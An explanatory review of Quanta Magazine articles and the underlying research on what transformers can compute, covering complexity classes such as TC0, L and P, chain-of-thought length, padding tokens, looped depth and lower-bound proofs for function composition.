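# Quanta Magazine on what transformers can compute and what chain of thought adds

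## The three articles and the ideas they rest on

A transformer is the kind of neural network on which nearly every large language model in use today is built. Theoretical computer scientists study what transformers can compute in principle. Between March 2024 and July 2026, Quanta Magazine, an online magazine of science and mathematics, ran three main articles on the subject for general readers.

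Quanta Magazine published *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, by staff writer Ben Brubaker, on 21 March 2024. Brubaker reported that several teams had turned to complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, to explain why language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. According to the article, these steps add computing power but can require a great deal of computation.

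Anil Ananthaswamy followed on 31 January 2025 with a more pessimistic article, *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. Ananthaswamy connected Nouha Dziri's experiments, in which models failed at multiplication and logic puzzles, with proofs by Binghui Peng and colleagues about chaining lookups. The article described a "hard limit" to what these models can do.

John Pavlus's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* appeared on 31 July 2026, after a model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Pavlus asks whether the text such a model writes before its answer is reasoning at all. He ends up treating "reasoning" as shorthand, like the "horse" in horsepower, until someone can explain the mechanism more clearly.

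### From a text to the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes how a transformer processes them. The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers.

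Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at a given position the network computes a "query", and from the vector at that position and each earlier one a "key" and a "value". Multiplying the query with a key gives a score. A function named softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights that add up to one:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

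Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position then receives the weighted average of the values, so tokens with high scores contribute most. The second half of the layer, a feedforward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into a choice of next token. One run through all the layers is called a single pass.

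Within a layer, each token's new vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, so a computer can calculate all of them at the same time. Recurrent networks, an older design, read text one token at a time, and each step needed the result of the step before. The difference matters most in training, where the full text already exists. A transformer can predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all at once, and engineers can spread the work over many processors. According to Brubaker's article, networks had at most a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes) before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. By 2024 the largest transformers had more than a trillion.

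The drawback of this design is that a single pass goes through the same number of layers whether the input is a one-digit sum or a page of equations. A longer input increases the amount of work done in parallel but not the number of sequential steps.

This changes when a transformer reads back its own output. In ordinary use, it writes one token, appends it to the input and runs again. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in a single pass. If it may write other tokens first, each pass can use the result of the one before, and these intermediate tokens are called its chain of thought. A network of 80 layers that writes 1,000 of them goes through 80,000 layers in sequence before it answers. Each pass adds little information, fewer than 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But the tokens accumulate, and every later pass can use all of them, much as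 a schoolchild adding two 20-digit numbers uses the digits already on the paper.

In 2022 a team at Google showed that asking models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed out of their reach. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, companies have sold reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. Companies usually train them to do this by reinforcement learning.

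### What a network could do and what training finds

Most of the theory is about a network's expressivity, meaning the problems it can solve with at least one setting of its parameters. This work leaves out learnability, which is whether training reaches such a setting by starting from random values and making many small corrections.

Some position of a guitar's six pegs puts it in tune, but whether a beginner who turns them a little at a time, by ear, ever finds that position depends on the beginner and the method. Similarly, a proof that no setting of a transformer works means that no training method can succeed, while a proof that some setting works doesn't show that training will find it.

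The gap shows up in real networks. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* describes a two-layer transformer that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. With a single addition to the training, a network of the same size reached 99% accuracy, so two layers were enough.

### TC0, L and P

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and three classes recur in the work on transformers.

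TC0 is the smallest of these classes and is defined using circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. TC0 circuits use NOT, AND, OR and majority gates, and a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth solve it for every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. These circuits therefore compute in a fixed number of rounds, with many gates working at once in each round. They can multiply two long numbers.

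The likeness to a transformer is easy to see, and a theorem supports it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that answer in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0 if their numbers have logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits grows as the logarithm of the input's length, from about ten bits for a thousand tokens to about twenty for a million.

L, for logarithmic space, contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a working memory of that same tiny size, enough to hold a few positions in the input but not to copy it. Suppose each card in a stack names another card, and the task is to find where the trail from the first card leads after a thousand moves. The computer only has to remember the current card and the number of moves made. But the moves come one after another, and nobody knows how to follow a trail of arbitrary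 length in a fixed number of rounds.

P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length, with no separate limit on memory. Solving a system of linear equations is in P.

Every problem in TC0 is also in L, and every problem in L is also in P. Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before, but there is no proof, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. Many limits on transformers are therefore conditional. It is a theorem that a single pass stays within TC0, but the claim that a single pass cannot solve linear equations also requires linear equations to lie outside TC0, as most theorists think they do. If TC0 equaled P, this limit would disappear. Not every limit is conditional, since one of the proofs by Peng and colleagues, from December 2024, needs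 no unproved conjecture.

Nearly all of these theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. A proof that a network of a given size must eventually fail at some task may not show whether the failures begin at fifty tokens or at fifty billion, and real models read a bounded window of text (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example). The theorems also concern perfect performance. Daniel Hsu, a machine learning researcher at Columbia University, pointed out in Brubaker's article that a transformer might handle special cases of a supposedly impossible problem quite well.

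Positive results need the same care, because a construction that works on paper with logarithmic precision can break on a real chip. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) argue that rounding can disrupt earlier constructions of this kind at short context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers.

### Transformers as Turing machines

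In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of rules. Such a device, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing complete.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that an idealized transformer that reads back its output is Turing complete. Their network produces one output vector for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's internal state and the symbol under its head. To produce the next vector, the network first looks up the rule for that state and symbol, which gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. It then uses attention over all the earlier outputs to add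 up the moves so far and find which cell the head is on. Finally, it uses attention to find the most recent step at which the head was on that cell, and copies the symbol the machine wrote there. The network can therefore reconstruct the one cell it needs from its past outputs instead of storing the tape, and three layers are enough for this part of the computation.

Brubaker wrote that the result relied on "some unrealistic assumptions" but didn't list them. Pérez and colleagues discuss them in their paper. The numbers inside their network have unlimited precision, which the proof needs because positions grow without limit. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position markers, and they showed that their transformer is then no longer Turing complete. They also used hard attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, so the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in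 the earlier example become 1, 0 and 0. Real transformers use softmax, which always puts some weight on the wrong positions.

Whether softmax transformers are Turing complete was an open question for six years. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, proved that they are. Softmax attention is poor at picking out one exact position but good at counting, so the proof uses a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has a finite list of rules and a few counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero, and it is just as powerful as a Turing machine. Each token in the chain of thought records the rule just applied, and the network works out a counter's value by counting how often each rule has occurred. For example, to check whether a text has an even number of a's, the network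 writes tokens that mean "subtract two" until the number of a's minus twice the number of those tokens is zero or less. It accepts if the result is exactly zero.

The construction needs a great deal of computation when the order of the symbols matters. The network has to turn the input into numbers, which it does by writing filler tokens until the length of the whole sequence, in binary, encodes the pattern of the input. For an input of 40 symbols, this takes more than two trillion filler tokens. The construction also needs a special relative positional encoding, an extra term in the attention scores that depends on pairs of positions.

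Kolaitis and Sengupta list this theorem as one for softmax attention with logarithmic precision. Brösamle and Eckstein describe it as using an exponential number of steps and precision proportional to the simulated machine's running time, and a comparison table in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) lists the precision as unbounded. The first two accounts are probably compatible, because if the chain is exponentially longer than the machine's running time, the logarithm of the chain's length is proportional to that running time. With a chain that long, logarithmic precision is a demanding requirement, even though it sounds close to practice.

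Jiang and colleagues also address learnability, which sets their paper apart. They prove that an idealized training procedure, shown all inputs up to some sufficient length, finds a network that works at every length. They then trained real transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, accuracy for numbers in binary was 100% with the special encoding and zero without it.

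Researchers still disagree about how much "Turing complete" should cover. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete on inputs of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought, because its position markers start to repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. With an external memory and simple tools, the combined system is Turing complete. Qiao and colleagues count Jiang and colleagues among those who build a new network for each input length. Brösamle and Eckstein read Jiang and colleagues' theorem as covering all lengths with one network. This reading fits Jiang and colleagues' paper better, since its definition of a transformer has no length limit. However, the transformers in that paper multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the length,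 which the networks of Qiao and colleagues do not.

Brösamle and Eckstein took a more practical approach. They keep softmax and low precision and let the network's depth and width grow logarithmically with the number of steps it must simulate. The length of the chain of thought is then only proportional to the machine's running time. To test whether this result predicts anything about training, they trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku. Six-layer models did badly on the longest chains, of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, which fits their theorem. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits, a remedy based on the older theorems, made almost no difference. They tested only one task, and they warn that expressivity does not generally imply learnability.

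Turing completeness sets no limit on the length of the chain. In the research behind Brubaker's article, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a short chain or from one about as long as its input.

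## March 2024: how writing out steps adds computing power

### The cost of answering at once

Merrill and Sabharwal began working together in 2021, as Merrill was about to leave a fellowship at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They suspected that the parallel design of transformers limited what they could compute. They confirmed this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) for transformers that must answer in a single pass. Such a network can solve only problems in TC0 if its internal numbers have logarithmic precision.

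The proof turns the network into a circuit one piece at a time. Every value in the network has at most c log n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant, so its bits can form at most nᶜ patterns, a polynomial number. A circuit can therefore compute any function of those bits with a lookup table, using one AND gate for each pattern and one OR gate for each output bit. With NOT gates at the start, the table has depth three, whatever the function.

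Lookup tables can compute the attention scores, the division that turns scores into weights, and the feedforward network. The remaining step is the sums in attention, which combine information from the whole input. Circuits with majority gates can add n short numbers in some fixed depth s, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

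Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any architecture as easy to parallelize as the transformer will have similar limits. They added that the limits might even help by narrowing what a network has to search through in training, but they had no evidence for this.

Real networks may be weaker still, because computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits and round after every addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a single pass, transformers with these limits can only solve problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Such transformers can't tell whether a long enough string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, a problem known as parity.

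### Five cups

Tracking a cup in a shell game is probably a problem outside TC0. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first and third gives CBADE, and then swapping the third and fifth gives CBEDA. The problem is to find where cup A is after n swaps.

Someone watching the game only has to remember the current order. A transformer answering in a single pass has to combine all n swaps in a fixed number of layers. Counting how often each swap occurs doesn't help, since the result depends on the sequence they occur in. The network could merge neighboring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, but a thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million twenty.

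In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking five objects in this way is as hard as any problem in NC1. This class contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve when each gate has at most two inputs. It lies between TC0 and L. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, in which case no transformer can play the game in a single pass for every n. (With four cups, the problem is in TC0.)

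The game becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Each pass then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. Because there are only 120 possible arrangements, a small table can list every result.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task with arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, about what guessing among five options would give. With a chain of thought, the networks learned the task well. The written steps also give a network more to learn from, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back. These networks did much worse, which suggests that the benefit comes from reusing the intermediate results.

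### What a chain of a given length adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer's computing power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it with a chain of about t tokens. An ordinary computer can use memory proportional to t + log n to simulate a transformer that reads an input of length n and writes t tokens, since it can store the chain and recompute everything else. Simulation takes time proportional to t² + n², up to logarithmic factors.

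A logarithmic chain, about ten tokens for an input of a thousand, adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that it can't take a transformer beyond L, and they knew of no problem for which it helped. Li and colleagues lowered the limit to TC0, the same as with no chain. They argued that a chain this short has only polynomially many possible versions, so a circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written.

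A linear chain, one whose length is proportional to the input's, is enough for all regular languages. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once, including the cup game. Linear chains can't go beyond the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class that includes everything a computer can decide with memory proportional to the input. The gain over a single pass depends on the conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0, but *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) later proved a benefit for another task without any conjecture.

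With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believed this was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. But they thought polynomially many passes through a large model would probably be intractable in practice. If the chain has n³ tokens, for example, an input of 1,000 tokens leads to a chain of a billion.

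### Rebuilding a Turing machine's memory

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that t tokens can replace t steps of a Turing machine by adapting a construction from Pérez and colleagues. In the original construction, each output records one step, and the network searches this record for the last time the machine's head was on the current cell. Merrill and Sabharwal's version does not need unlimited precision or special position markers.

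The difficulty is that attention computes averages, while the position of the head is a sum of moves. If the head is on cell 3 at position 10 of the text, the average move is 0.3. If it is on cell 3 again at position 20, the average is 0.15, and the network has to map both numbers to the same cell.

Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, the layer-norm hash, uses a standard component of transformers called layer normalization, which shifts a vector so that its entries average zero and rescales it to a fixed length. The network can also compute 1/10 and 1/20, by attending equally to all earlier tokens and counting only the first. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) have different lengths but point in the same direction, that of (3, 1). The hash of a pair is

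φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

The mirrored entries make the average zero from the start, so that normalization only removes the difference in length. Both pairs now give the same vector. For cells q and k, the product of the two hashes is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 when q and k are the same and is smaller otherwise, so attention can use it as a score to find earlier visits to the cell. Another term in the score favors the most recent visit.

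The differences between scores can be tiny. Comparing cells 3 and 4 gives a score of 0.997, and comparing cells 100 and 101 gives a score about five billionths below 1. Ordinary softmax would blend the two cells. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume saturated attention, which divides all the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score.

They also assume that attention at each position covers the earlier tokens but not the position itself, and that layer normalization can act on a selected part of a vector, which they call projected pre-norm. David Chiang, a researcher at the University of Notre Dame, had noticed that an earlier version of the paper didn't match standard transformers on layer normalization. The upper limits on what chains can do hold without any of the three assumptions.

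### The Peking University result

In May 2023, Feng, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Peking University, had already shown in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that written steps help transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations, using numbers that wrap around at a prime as hours do on a clock. If NC1 is larger than TC0, the size of a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. With written steps, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. Each step carries out one operation or eliminates one variable, and the networks use ordinary softmax attention.

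Feng and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn such solutions in training. Three-layer transformers trained on worked solutions were almost perfectly accurate, even on systems of five equations, whose solutions run to about 500 tokens. Networks of three to five layers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60% across the study's tasks. On arithmetic, a network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well with 16 to 18. The training data had a million examples per task, with every step written out, so the experiments don't show that a network would discover the method from answers alone.

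### What Quanta's readers learned

In Quanta Magazine, Brubaker credits both teams and handles the conjectures carefully, writing that many problems "are thought to lie outside" the class a transformer can solve in a single pass. He also warns that proving a transformer can do something doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do it, and he includes Hsu's point about special cases.

The article names no complexity class, which is sensible for general readers, but it also leaves out the equivalence with P. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Because the article omits this while saying that chains of thought have to be long, and very long for many problems, the result sounds more discouraging than it is. The emphasis on the computation required came partly from Merrill, who told Brubaker that chain of thought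 "might not be the most economical way" around the limits of a single pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a chain of thought helps when its length grows in proportion to the input and can hardly help when it grows only logarithmically. They left open what happens in between. The article's claim that they proved a chain only really begins to help when it grows in proportion to the input therefore goes further than the proof. Chains that grow more slowly than the input can be useful. If a text describes a thousand swaps followed by 999,000 irrelevant tokens, a chain of about a thousand steps solves the problem, although a thousand is only the square root of the input's length.

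### More layers instead of more tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal then looked for a more efficient method. In the cup game, merging swaps in pairs takes a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of swaps, so a network whose depth grows at that rate might not need a chain of thought. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer can recognize every regular language without a chain if it repeats a block of layers about log n times for an input of length n. Such a transformer can also determine whether a directed graph contains a route between two points. If the usual conjectures hold, a logarithmic number of written tokens would not be enough for either task.

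For regular languages, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to process n tokens if each layer has its own parameters. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 tokens and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000, which don't match the formula. The limit of a fixed depth may therefore matter little for a large model on this kind of task, if training finds the solution.

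Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on a task much like the cup game. Doubling the length a network could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Making the network wider helped far less, because the width had to grow exponentially with the length. Even with logarithmic depth, transformers can't solve linear equations unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists expect.

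Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, asked how short a chain can be when depth is fixed and each attention head looks at exactly one position. They proved, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that parity requires a chain at least proportional to the input length. If the chain were much shorter, one could fix some of the input bits so that the heads never attended to most of the others. The answer would then not depend on those bits, but parity depends on every bit. The same approach gives linear lower bounds for the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and routes in a graph. In experiments with up to 500 bits, small transformers still learned parity when the chain contained only every third step, but generally not when it was shorter.

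In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) also found linear bounds, in a model that restricts how much information can pass from earlier to later parts of a text. One problem they studied is deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. When they gave such problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input, and performance fell substantially when they set the token limit too low.

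These bounds depend heavily on the assumptions made about attention. Parity needs a chain of thought that grows linearly with the input in Amiri and colleagues' model, but no chain in Tomlinson and colleagues' model. A transformer with logarithmic precision that can average over all tokens can compare the numbers of 1s and 0s in a single pass. GPT-5.2's behavior is evidence that chains grow linearly in practice, but it can't establish that every transformer needs them to.

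### Whether the tokens have to mean anything

If extra tokens help by giving a network more computation, meaningless ones might help too. Experiments have given mixed results. Li and colleagues recount that in Google's original work on chain-of-thought prompting, a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered immediately. But in 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can benefit from a chain of one repeated filler token. Amiri and colleagues point out that models might therefore do computation that nobody can check by reading the output.

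Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that a transformer of fixed depth that receives polynomially many blank tokens after its input can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Researchers already knew that it couldn't solve problems outside TC0, but not that it could solve every problem in it. The blanks serve as working space. For instance, to check a statement about every pair of positions in a text of length n, the network can assign one blank to each of the n² pairs and examine them all at once.

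Dots therefore add parallel computing power but no serial power. They are all there from the start, so none can carry the result of an earlier pass, and even a million dots won't help with the cup game if NC1 is larger than TC0. Writing out each arrangement helps because the model works it out from the previous one. Amiri and colleagues proved that even parity would need more than polynomially many dots if each attention head sees only one position. This is consistent with the padding theorem, which covers parity because parity is in TC0, since Merrill and Sabharwal's attention heads can average over many positions.

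Blank tokens become more powerful when combined with repeated layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens and a depth that grows as a power of log n can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems with fast parallel solutions. In April 2025, Quanta published an article on a related idea, language models that do some of their reasoning without words. These models pass vectors from one round of computation to the next instead of reducing each intermediate result to a single token.

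### An architecture based on the theory

Brubaker's article in Quanta Magazine ended by suggesting that complexity theory could help researchers compare architectures that might replace the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal later tried this with a large team at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model in which three of every four layers are recurrent. These layers carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, but in a form that still allows parallel processing during training.

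Recurrent layers can follow the five cups, but their fixed memory can't hold a long list. Attention layers can look up any item in a list but lose track of the cups. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of the two can solve a problem that requires both abilities, in which a program shuffles five pointers and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a list. Recurrent layers can't solve it alone, and neither can attention layers if the usual conjecture is true.

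In the original version of the recurrent layers, an update could at most blend two entries of the memory into their average. Doubling one coefficient allows an update to exchange them, which is what a swap of two cups requires. In tests with short programs, the hybrid with this change tracked the variables almost perfectly through 128 updates. Without the change, accuracy fell to 36%.

The team then compared the full hybrid model with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size with largely the same training. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. It was slightly worse at code after the main phase of training, but after a further phase it led in every main category. When the team adapted both models to long texts using the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 on a test with texts of about 64,000 tokens.

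The ability to track swaps may not explain these gains, since few MMLU questions resemble a shell game. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that predicting ordinary text involves many small computations, and that a more expressive network can learn more of them from the same data. They leave testing this to future work.

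## January 2025: proofs about chaining lookups together

Suppose a prompt includes the facts that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. To give the birth date of Frédéric's father, a model has to look up the father and then use the result in a second lookup. Mathematicians call this function composition. Ananthaswamy used the example in Quanta Magazine to introduce the proofs behind the article's "hard limit". Binghui Peng published these proofs in February and December 2024, with different colleagues each time.

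### Faye, Grace and Xavier

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions if their tables are large enough. The proof starts with three people who all know the name x, Frédéric Chopin. Grace also has a table g that lists the fathers of n people, and Faye has a table f that lists n birth dates. Xavier has only the name. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other, and Xavier has to work out f(g(x)), the birth date of Chopin's father.

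Grace sends "Nicolas Chopin". Faye doesn't know who the father is, so she can't pick out the right entry and has to send her whole table. If each of the n entries can take n values, there are nⁿ possible tables, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two different tables produce the same message. Those tables give different birth dates for at least one person, and if that person is the father, Xavier can't know which date is right.

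In a transformer layer, the token that names Chopin plays Xavier's part. Attention gives it a weighted average over the prompt, which is one sum divided by another, and both sums split into contributions from the three people:

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

Faye's contribution F consists of d numbers, where d is the size of an attention head's output, and F′ is a single number. With H heads and p bits per number, all the information the token receives from Faye's table fits into H(d+1)p bits. If this is less than n log n, the layer must fail on some prompts, whatever it computes afterwards.

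Assume a layer with 96 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the size usually given for OpenAI's GPT-3. Then H(d+1)p is 96 × 129 × 16, or 198,144 bits, and n log n exceeds this at about 14,350 entries per table. The two tables together would run to nearly 29,000 sentences, about the length of a long novel. (The theorem's wording calls d the embedding dimension, which would raise the threshold to about 950,000 entries, but the proof uses only the size of a head's output.)

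Just above the threshold, the theorem guarantees very few errors. For random tables, the error rate is at least

(n log n − H(d+1)p) / (3n log n)

which comes to about 18% at 28,700 entries and never exceeds a third. Real layers probably do much worse. The proof lets Grace encode her table in the cleverest way possible, while attention can only send weighted sums. Peng and colleagues also give examples of language models failing on far smaller tables, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

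The proof depends less on composition than the Chopin example suggests. It puts no limit on Grace's help, so the only difficulty is using Faye's table. Peng and colleagues remark that the same argument applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer has to appear at the last token. A single layer determines what that token attends to before the token has any information about Einstein's name.

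In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) found the same pattern for looking up one bit in a list. A small one-layer transformer can do it if the last token contains the position to look up. If the position comes at the start of the prompt and the model answers at a separate end token, the task takes two layers.

Ananthaswamy quotes Peng as saying that a one-layer transformer fails when it has fewer parameters than the domain has elements. The theorem is much stronger than this summary. The query, key and value matrices of a GPT-3-sized layer have about 450 million parameters, so the rule as quoted would not apply to tables with fewer than 450 million entries.

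### Many layers, with a conjecture

The argument about Faye fails for two layers, because the first layer can find the father and the second can look up the date. For deeper networks, Peng and colleagues used the fact that a computer can simulate a single pass with very little memory by recomputing values instead of storing them. A single pass can therefore solve only problems in L, a limit that is looser than TC0 but easier to prove.

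Most theorists believe that L is smaller than NL, the class of problems that a machine with the same tiny memory could solve if it always guessed correctly. Peng and colleagues list five tasks that transformers cannot solve for large enough inputs if this conjecture or a related one holds.

| Task | Question | Impossible in a single pass unless |
|---|---|---|
| Derivability | Does a series of permitted steps lead from a starting point to a goal? | L = NL |
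| 2-SAT | Can conditions of the form "A or B" all hold at once? | L = NL |
| Horn SAT | Can rules of the form "if A and B, then C" all hold at once? | L = P |
| Circuit evaluation | What does a given circuit output for given inputs? | L = P |
| Mod 2 SAT | Does a system of linear equations in 0s and 1s have a solution? | L = Mod 2L, a class based on counting modulo two |

Peng and colleagues think this largely explains Dziri's experiments, since multiplication amounts to evaluating an arithmetic circuit and logic puzzles are satisfiability problems. The link is weaker for multiplication, because the theorem allows any circuit to be given as part of the input, whereas multiplication always uses circuits of the same kind and lies in TC0. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out transformers doing multiplication.

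Peng and colleagues also note that the limit applies only to tasks with more dependent steps than the logarithm of the prompt's length. They call such results "mere warnings" because the limit is asymptotic as well as conditional. The limit no longer applies if a transformer can write polynomially many steps, because all five tasks are in P.

### Many layers, without a conjecture

Ten months later, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for any fixed number of layers without an unproved conjecture. Their task is a more elaborate chain of lookups. After the first lookup, each function takes two inputs, the previous result and a new item w from the question:

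i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, followed by the question. The table for the last lookup, by far the largest, therefore comes first. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the model processes this table's entries without any information about the question or the other lookups.

The proof treats each part of the prompt as a player and each layer as a round of messages. The size of each message depends on H, d, p and the length of the part that receives it. After every round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible tables that would all have led to the same messages. After L rounds, this set still contains tables that require different answers, and the final token can't tell them apart. An L-layer transformer therefore cannot compose L functions in this way if

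Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the number of tokens in the prompt. Chen and colleagues show that a similar limit for transformers whose tokens can attend in both directions would also solve a notoriously hard problem about circuits. Such transformers need only about log L layers for this task, because they can combine neighboring tables in parallel.

For a prompt of a million tokens, the bound is about 2.4 for a single layer, where the exponent is 1/16, and 1.06 for two layers. A GPT-3-sized layer has an Hdp of 196,608, and even one head that outputs a single 16-bit number has an Hdp of 16, so the inequality rules out no real model. Ruling out a single GPT-3-sized layer would require a prompt of about 10⁸⁵ tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

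These numbers come from the method of proof and don't show where failures begin. For one layer, the argument about Faye gives a threshold in the tens of thousands of sentences. The theorem is useful because it shows that, as prompts get longer, a transformer of any fixed depth that solves this task must grow at least as fast as some power of the prompt's length. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it appears to be an open question whether the same holds for simpler chains, in which each lookup depends only on the one before.

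### "Always beyond the ability"

Ananthaswamy concluded from the December proof that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". Yet Chen and colleagues show in the same paper that transformers with one extra layer can solve their task easily. With L + 1 layers, each layer can do one lookup with a single attention head, and the network's size only has to grow as a power of log n.

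A one-layer transformer can also solve the task if it writes L steps, recording the result of one lookup in each token and using it for the next. This was the first proof, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that a chain of thought makes a task easier for transformers. Ananthaswamy's article doesn't mention the proof.

According to the theorem, for every transformer there is a chain of lookups that it can't follow in a single pass. This doesn't rule out a larger transformer following that same chain. Peng explains this correctly in the article, saying that "if your model gets larger, you can solve much harder problems," but that even harder problems can then defeat the larger model. Later, Ananthaswamy refers more carefully to tasks beyond "a given system's abilities".

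The claim is right in that form. Any particular model has a fixed number of layers, so if its token budget is also fixed, problems that keep growing will eventually exceed what it can do. But the same is true of a laptop with fixed memory and a time limit, so this isn't much of a reason to prefer another architecture.

Peng and Papadimitriou's earlier paper with Narayanan adds some support, because it shows that the number of written steps must grow too. A one-layer transformer needs a number of steps at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)) to apply a function repeatedly to its own output, where n is again the size of the table. In the proof, Alice and Bob each hold half of the table, and every lookup leads to an entry in the other's half. Each written step corresponds to one exchange of messages between them. By a classic result, they would have to send far more information if they had too few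 exchanges.

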